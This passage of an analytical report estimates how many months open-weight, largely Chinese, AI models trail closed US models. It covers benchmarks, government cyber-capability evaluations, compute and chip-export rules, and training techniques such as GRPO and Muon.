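| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match two closed models from late 2025 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |

The estimated lag depends heavily on how it is measured, as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows. Raschka put the model 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI's rule gives no lag, because the model was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. In Cloutier and colleagues' tests, no open model caught up with GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

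Epoch AI's rule for ties is generous to open models. Its scores are uncertain because they depend on which benchmarks each model was tested on. For the May estimate, Epoch therefore drew many random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the index for each sample. It counted an open model as having caught up if it outscored the closed model in as few as 5% of the samples.

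When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The generous rule also makes it easier for an open model to count as having caught up when Epoch has less evidence about it, because its score then varies more between samples.

The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

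### Public and private tests

Open models do noticeably worse on questions that their developers have not seen. The comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model passing the same score, usually at every five percentage points. This lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows where the difference comes from. CAISI scores models with item response theory, a method from exam design. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

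p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, where a model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

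CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The choice of tests explains most of this disagreement. On six of CAISI's nine tests, V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5, and on four of those six it beat Opus 4.6. It fell far behind on the other three:

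| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench, because CAISI wrote it and has not published it, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also mostly secret. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight, so these three of the nine tests count for half of the total.

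The eight-month figure is open to reasonable objections because outsiders cannot check PortBench, CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a sample of the challenges, and CAISI works for a government competing with China. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. It also ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science exam, so a faulty set-up is unlikely.

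The same pattern appeared with GLM-5.2, whose coding ability Z.ai placed between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open model for coding, but it scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. All of these models scored at least 95% on the three mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly show a gap between them.

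Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This looks like an improvement on V4 Pro's eight-month lag, but the July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The most likely reason for the difference between public and private tests is that open developers train more heavily for public benchmarks. A developer can build thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble a published test without using its questions. Closed labs can do this too, but they have more paying business customers and depend less on benchmark scores for attention.

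Part of the difference could come from the testing. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies for open models so that the questions don't reach the developer. A badly configured host can lower the scores. Some closed companies may also have had an advantage on the private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. But CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and still found large gaps on PortBench, so bad hosting cannot explain the whole difference.

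The lag may be even longer in ordinary work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the combined tests of Cloutier and colleagues, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable for daily use. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks. A less common kind of test gives a similar impression. Open models were about seven months behind on a September 2026 benchmark, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly.

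### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster and faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. Models in the first era answered exam questions and wrote short pieces of code. In the second they reasoned at length before answering, and in the third they work as agents that use a computer. Each time, a closed lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and other developers work out how it did it.

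| Era | Early closed model | First open model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

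The comparison of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

The two analyses differ mainly on early 2025. The comparison of 17 benchmarks counts R1 as matching o1-preview at several marks in January, after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues found R1 still 12.1 points behind on their tests, so they counted it as catching up only with its May update, after 8.5 months. For 2026 the estimates are almost the same, at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks in the 17-benchmark comparison and 4.8 to 6 months in Cloutier and colleagues' analysis. A lag of about five months is therefore an increase from 4.3 months but a decrease from 8.5. The private benchmarks, with lags of 8 to 10 months, make the increase look larger.

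The halving trend is also fragile because it depends on few cases. If open models instead caught up with GPT-3.5 in December 2023, as Mistral's own tests of Mixtral suggested, the first lag was about nine months, and the lag barely shrank between the first era and the second.

An open model that matches an early closed model of an era may still trail the current best one. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives a lag of about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and between 2.9 and 3.7 in the third. By this measure open models have not gained on closed ones, although recent releases are often smaller improvements than earlier ones.

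Epoch AI described its four-month estimate as slightly larger than its earlier one. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates and the 90% confidence interval for the October estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Together, the estimates show no clear trend since early 2025 in the gap measured in months.

The gap in capability can grow even if the lag stays at four months, because closed models may improve more in those four months than they used to. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch's index in April 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

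### Hacking ability

Governments measure the lag in hacking ability separately. Defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models, without safeguards that the developer can enforce.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The lag was longer when models attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it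 has only a few such simulations.

Later that month the British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

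The gap was wider on ExploitBench, in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The top models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so for none.

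These results are compatible with a lag of a few months. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model that matched the frontier of March could therefore be only four months behind in July but far weaker than the best models. The joint assessment was preliminary, and its overall rating of K3 was very uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

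Estimates from outside government are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October study by Barry for Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The company Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of task models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

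Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do five months earlier. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had restricted access to Mythos Preview because it expected other models to gain this ability. But Epoch AI independently found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Even if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, it may not perform as well.

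#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 8 December, AISI published the first British government results for the strongest open model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Kimi with Mythos 5 on new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi's weights in November, so Kimi was about five months behind. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

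Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed a simulated attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. Neither model completed the hardest simulation, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed.

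Kimi's lag in hacking was five months, more than twice its 64-day general lag at release. Moonshot may have caused some of this difference. Maier writes that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. Even so, the model refused none of AISI's tasks.

### China and the United States

The lag between China and the United States can differ from the lag between open and closed models, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. In an analysis from early 2026, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models had been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

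Seven months is twice Epoch's average of 3.5 months for open models over almost the same period. One reason is that Meta's Llama model kept open models close to the frontier in the summer of 2024, while Chinese models were further behind. Epoch also used different rules for the two comparisons. It counted a Chinese model as level with an American one only if their scores were within one point, but an open model could be more than one point behind a closed one and still count as level if the difference was not statistically significant.

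Since then the two lags have become almost the same, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best open models are Chinese. Restricting the comparison of 17 benchmarks to Chinese open models barely changed its results from July 2024 onwards. Chinese companies have not got much closer to the frontier with closed models than with open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch's index in September 2025, the same as an open Qwen model from July.

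CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro officially measures how far China lags the United States, but it also works as an estimate of how far open models lag closed ones. The two lags would differ again if an American open model overtook the Chinese ones, or if a Chinese company kept its best model closed.

### Unreleased models

All of these lags start from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had it earlier. If both developers wait between finishing a model and releasing it, the lag between the finished models is

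lag in development = public lag + closed developer's wait − open developer's wait

The lag in development is longer than the public lag whenever the closed developer waits longer.

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days after training Mythos to release Claude Fable 5, if training finished in mid-February 2026. Ergo came out 175 days after Fable 5. If Amazon waited, say, 30 days before publishing Ergo, the lag in development would be 175 + 114 − 30 = 259 days, or about eight and a half months. This is a rough upper estimate, because Anthropic may have kept improving the model after February.

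Cloutier and colleagues don't think these waits explain why open models seem to be catching up faster, because closed developers waited longer in the past. If waits have really fallen from 218 days to 114, the development lag has shrunk by more than the public lag.

Developers also release some models to only a few customers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence. CAISI and AISI test such models and can count them in the frontier. Raschka's comparison leaves them out, and Epoch AI's index leaves out any model with too few public benchmark results. Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap may be too low for this reason and because open models do worse on private benchmarks.

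The public lag is what matters to someone choosing a model today. But a lab can use an unreleased model in its own research, so the lag in development is a better measure of which country's labs are ahead.

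## Does frontier capability depend on compute and closed research instead?

Computing power explains much of American closed models' lead, but it predicts a longer lead than anyone has measured. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, two leading Chinese models from late 2025 should have been one to two years behind American ones, but they were about five and seven months behind.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho argues in detail that frontier capability depends mainly on compute. Ho considers whether a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying its rivals' methods or training on the outputs of their models. Ho doubts that these strategies would be enough and concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, but allows that a big algorithmic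 breakthrough could change this.

### What a tenfold increase buys

The usual formula for scaling laws comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted the next token, and found that it closely followed

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

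N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. A bigger model or more training text lowers the loss, but each further increase helps less.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula also gives the best balance of model size (N) and text (D) for any compute budget. With that balance, the part of the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so ten times as much compute removes about 30% of it. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the total loss from about 1.91 to 1.85, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.80. These budgets are larger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, so the figures are only a guide.

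A model's loss is an imprecise guide to its useful abilities, and a capabilities index is a better one. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, or about 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, though some of that gain came from better data and methods. For models without reasoning, the score rose by only 6 points a year, although compute was growing just as fast. So the way labs used their compute also mattered a great deal.

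### Experiments, reinforcement learning and customers

Most of a lab's compute spending goes on experiments rather than the final training run, according to Ho, because labs have to find out which ideas still work in large models. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger runs, which favours the labs that can afford those runs.

Alibaba's Qwen team ran into this limit early on. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then Qwen's technical lead, described it at a Beijing summit in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he recalled that the team lacked the resources to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. The team later released the smaller model so that students with few chips could use it.

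A lab that copies another lab's method still has to run experiments. Ho notes that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Even if a lab knew exactly how a closed model worked on the day it was released, it might need three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, since the model has to attempt each task many times. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for this later stage as for the initial training, and that the model's performance kept improving as it used more. DeepSeek lists too little compute at this stage as one of three main weaknesses of open models on complex tasks, along with inefficient processing of long texts and poorer performance as agents. It also says the model knows less about the world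 than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek was promoting this model as comparable to GPT-5, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's shortcomings.

Serving customers also takes compute that could go to research. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Lin told the summit that serving customers used the vast majority of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI and others could put a huge amount into research on the next generation of models. Publishing the weights helps a little, because other companies can run the model on their own chips.

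### Secrets, users and revenue

Closed labs also have unpublished methods. Rivals eventually work out the main ideas, as Cloutier and colleagues describe, so a closed lab has to keep making discoveries to stay ahead. More compute lets it test more ideas.

Closed labs get feedback as well as money from their users. Anthropic's revenue grew from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic can spend this money on chips, and it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres, Colossus 1, and part of another.

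That deal counts against the view that chips alone are enough. xAI trained Grok 4 with more compute than any other known model, yet it later rented a whole data centre to a competitor. The compute view is more convincing when it includes research and revenue, as it usually does.

Revenue also pays for staff. Ho estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho also expects AI to speed up AI research more over the next few years. Labs that can run more copies of the best models would then pull further ahead, even if their advantage in chips stayed the same.

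### How large is the gap in resources?

Analysts often count chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI made these rough estimates for the end of 2025:

| Company | H100 equivalents | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Up from about 400,000 a year earlier |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million | Mostly rented from Amazon and Google |
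| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly in Colossus 1 and 2 |
| Google | About 5 million | Google DeepMind probably used less than half |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Includes chips for recommendations and advertising |

By then chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, nearly as many as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

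Chinese companies have far less compute. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Ho. Alibaba, which is much richer than either, promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and later said it would spend more. But the original three-year sum is only slightly more than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. At the January summit, Lin estimated that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China.

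Chinese chips don't yet make up for this. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, people in the industry repeatedly described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

At the summit, Lin put the chance that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, which he called very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his estimate as less than 20%. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that China's success with open models could be misleading, because most American models were closed and the real gap might be widening.

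Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought China's chances were quite high. He agreed that chips could be the bottleneck, particularly the lithography machines used to make them. But he was at least as worried that Chinese researchers preferred problems already shown to be solvable. More chips would leave more room for failed experiments, but would not necessarily change that preference.

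### From compute to months

If capability depended only on training compute, it would be easy to convert a gap in compute into a lag. Suppose the frontier model used R times as much compute as a Chinese model, and frontier training compute grows by a factor of g each year. The Chinese model is then at the level that the frontier had passed this long ago:

lag in years = ln R / ln g

For Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, R is about 33. Epoch AI currently estimates g at 5, and one of its summaries gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. With g at 5, the lag is 2.2 years.

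The date 2.2 years before Grok 4's release in July 2025 falls in the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-4 scored 125.8, even though Qwen3-Max used slightly less compute, so compute alone doesn't explain the difference. The first American model to score as high as Qwen3-Max was o3, which came out about five months earlier.

Grok 4 may not be the best comparison, because it seems to have used its compute inefficiently. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150.0, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, although Epoch thinks it used only about an eighth as much compute. GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that Moonshot released that November, used an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴. The ratio R is then about 16, which gives a predicted lag of 1.7 years.

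These predicted lags are too long in one respect, because they assume that a lab with the frontier's old compute budget must also use the frontier's old methods. Chinese labs can use today's methods. In a 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, better methods would make each FLOP 2.8 times as productive after a year. If both countries benefit equally, the frontier's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year rather than fivefold, so a lab with the same methods but fewer chips trails by less time.

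| Comparison | Compute ratio | Predicted lag, compute alone | Range if g is 4 to 6 | Predicted lag, equally good methods | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | 33 | 26 months | 23 to 30 months | 16 months | 5 months |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 21 months | 18 to 24 months | 12 months | 7 months |

The predicted lag is longer than the measured one in every case, but the inputs are very uncertain. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 "speculative" and the one for Kimi K2 Thinking "likely". If methods are equally good and GPT-5 used about 5 times as much compute as Kimi, instead of the estimated 16, the predicted lag would match the measured one. For the lags to match in the case of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max, the estimated compute ratio would have to be about ten times too high.

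The scores are uncertain too. The 90% confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the scores of both o3-mini, from January 2025, and GPT-5.2, from that December. Counting only final training runs also leaves out the compute used for experiments, where the American labs' advantage may be larger.

### Why hasn't the lead grown?

The short lag is one difficulty for the compute view. Another, which Lambert described in February 2026, is that the leading American labs were getting only fairly small margins from their advantages. These labs have vastly more compute for research, as well as more purchased data and user data, and Lambert wrote that many people would have expected their lead to grow. He still expects open models to stay in what he calls "perpetual catch-up".

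Ho suggests diminishing returns as one explanation. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to a score, a lab with ten times its rival's compute leads by about the same number of points whether the two labs spend millions or billions. Its lead grows only if the ratio of their compute grows. Ho tentatively guesses that the overall ratio hasn't changed much, and he thinks this is why the gap in capability hasn't either.

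This explains well why the lead has been steady, but not why it is so short in months. Diminishing returns slow the leader too. Even if a tenfold increase in compute adds few points, a lab with 1/33 of the leader's compute still has to wait until it can afford an equally large run.

Lambert's other explanation is that benchmarks hide part of closed models' lead. He writes in Interconnects that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities each model has.

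In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, its V3.2 model scored 93.1% on a well-known mathematics competition, close to GPT-5's 94.6%. The researchers also had an AI agent invent practice tasks, such as planning a trip within a complicated budget, and tried 50 of them on several models. An experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 12% on the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%.

Models with similar scores can also differ in how many tokens they need. A special version of DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 2701 on programming contests, almost the same as the 2708 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But it wrote about 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with 22,000 for Gemini, and needing three and a half times as many tokens is a serious handicap for a company with few chips. DeepSeek limited the length of the standard version's answers to keep costs down, which also lowered its scores.

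News reports sometimes mix up different abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks ten weeks after his statement, and took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But those were general benchmarks, and K3 was much weaker than the top American models at exploiting software flaws, so its benchmark results did not disprove Amodei's estimate.

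Better tests therefore bring the measured lag somewhat closer to the lag predicted from compute. On private benchmarks, the lag is eight to ten months. That is fairly close to the 12 months predicted for GPT-5 and Kimi if methods are equally good, but well short of the prediction for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max.

Ho thinks the American data centres now under construction could widen the US lead in both compute and capability. By early December 2026 the capability lead had not grown on the general index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three months behind.

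American compute may not keep growing at the recent rate either. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, and Epoch AI notes that they can do this for only a few more years before they are using most of the supply. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that around 2027 runs will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense. If American growth slowed while China's continued, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would shrink. If both slowed equally, China would take longer to cross a tenfold gap, so its lag in months would grow.

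### The November 2026 rule

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions have had gaps and reversals. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing them case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). On 31 May it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese lab could still rent chips that someone else owned in a country such as Malaysia.

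A rule that took effect on 19 November limits such rentals. Four days earlier, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

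The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips would take more than five months to train a model like Kimi K2 Thinking. The limit allows modest experiments and small models, but not anything near the frontier. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips across them.

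Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face possible export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot falls further behind the frontier between releases, so a 12-month interval would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before.

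The effect on China as a whole could be smaller, because labs with enough chips at home could keep releasing models on schedule. Moonshot's forecast is also for a complete loss of access, but some data centres may get licences. Still, the forecast is a more direct sign that compute matters than any comparison of benchmark scores, because it comes from the developer of the strongest open model.

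## Why have Chinese open models stayed close with less compute?

Chinese open models have stayed close mostly because AI methods improve quickly and any capable lab can adopt them, even one with few chips. Even allowing for this, Chinese labs seem to get about two to three and a half times as much out of their compute as expected. Training on the outputs of American models could explain most of the difference, but so could better designs or errors in the compute estimates. There is little evidence that publishing a model makes its developer's next one better.

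### How much needs explaining?

In the earlier comparison, the forecast from compute alone put Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 21 months behind GPT-5. Assuming equally good methods cut the predicted lag to 12 months, and the measured lag was seven. Methods available to everyone therefore explain nine of the 14 months by which Kimi beat the compute-only forecast, and something else must explain the other five.

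Those five months can also be expressed as efficiency. If the frontier's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a lag of seven months corresponds to an effective gap of

14^(7/12) ≈ 4.7

GPT-5 used an estimated 16 times as much compute as Kimi, though OpenAI has never confirmed how much it used. On that estimate, Kimi must have got about 3.4 times as much out of each operation as GPT-5 did. If the true lag is eight to ten months, as private benchmarks suggest, the factor is only 1.8 to 2.8. Two or three modest advantages together could easily produce a factor of that size.

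### Techniques from Chinese open labs

Chinese labs have published many techniques that save computation or memory. Nearly all of them improve on earlier American work:

| Technique | Published by | What it does | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts with many small experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Uses a small part of a very large model for each token | Google, 2017 |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Makes reinforcement learning cheaper | OpenAI, 2017 |
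| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Shrinks the memory a model needs for long texts | Google, 2019 |
| Muon for large models | Moonshot, February and July 2025 | Gets more learning out of each training step | Keller Jordan, 2024 |
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Looks back at 2,048 selected tokens instead of the whole text | OpenAI, 2019 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, October 2025 | Replaces most of the growing memory with one of fixed size | MIT and Nvidia, 2024 |

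GRPO is the method DeepSeek used to train R1 to reason. To learn efficiently from its attempts at a problem, a model needs to know whether each answer was better than expected. OpenAI's older method, PPO, trained a second network to predict the expected score, and that network was often as large as the model itself. DeepSeek dropped the second network. Its model attempts each problem several times, and the average score of those attempts serves as the expectation. The advantage of attempt i, which has score rᵢ, is

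Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, with a limit on the change in each step. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

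Muon is an optimiser, the part of the training software that decides how to change the weights after each batch of text. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the size of the step separately for each weight. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It keeps a running average of the recommended changes, M, which can be factored as

M = UΣVᵀ

The entries of Σ measure how strongly M pushes in each direction, and usually a few directions dominate. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction equal strength, so the model also learns from weaker signals. Keller Jordan, who later joined OpenAI, introduced Muon in 2024 and tested it on small models. Moonshot adapted it to larger models and reported that Muon needed about 52% as much training compute as AdamW.

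When Moonshot scaled Muon up further for Kimi K2, some of the scores that attention uses to compare tokens grew so large that they could destabilize training. To limit them, its engineers check the largest score s in each attention head and, if it exceeds 100, multiply the weights on both sides of the comparison by √(100/s). If s is 400, they halve both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100. Moonshot reported training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the loss.

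American developers of open models use several of these techniques. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with a variant of GRPO, Nvidia has used GRPO for Nemotron models, and Essential AI in San Francisco ran its own tests of Muon in 2025. Much less is known about the closed labs. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, but they use an older kind of attention from Google instead of DeepSeek's latent attention, and OpenAI's closed models may differ. OpenAI released o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1, so it did not need GRPO to train models to reason.

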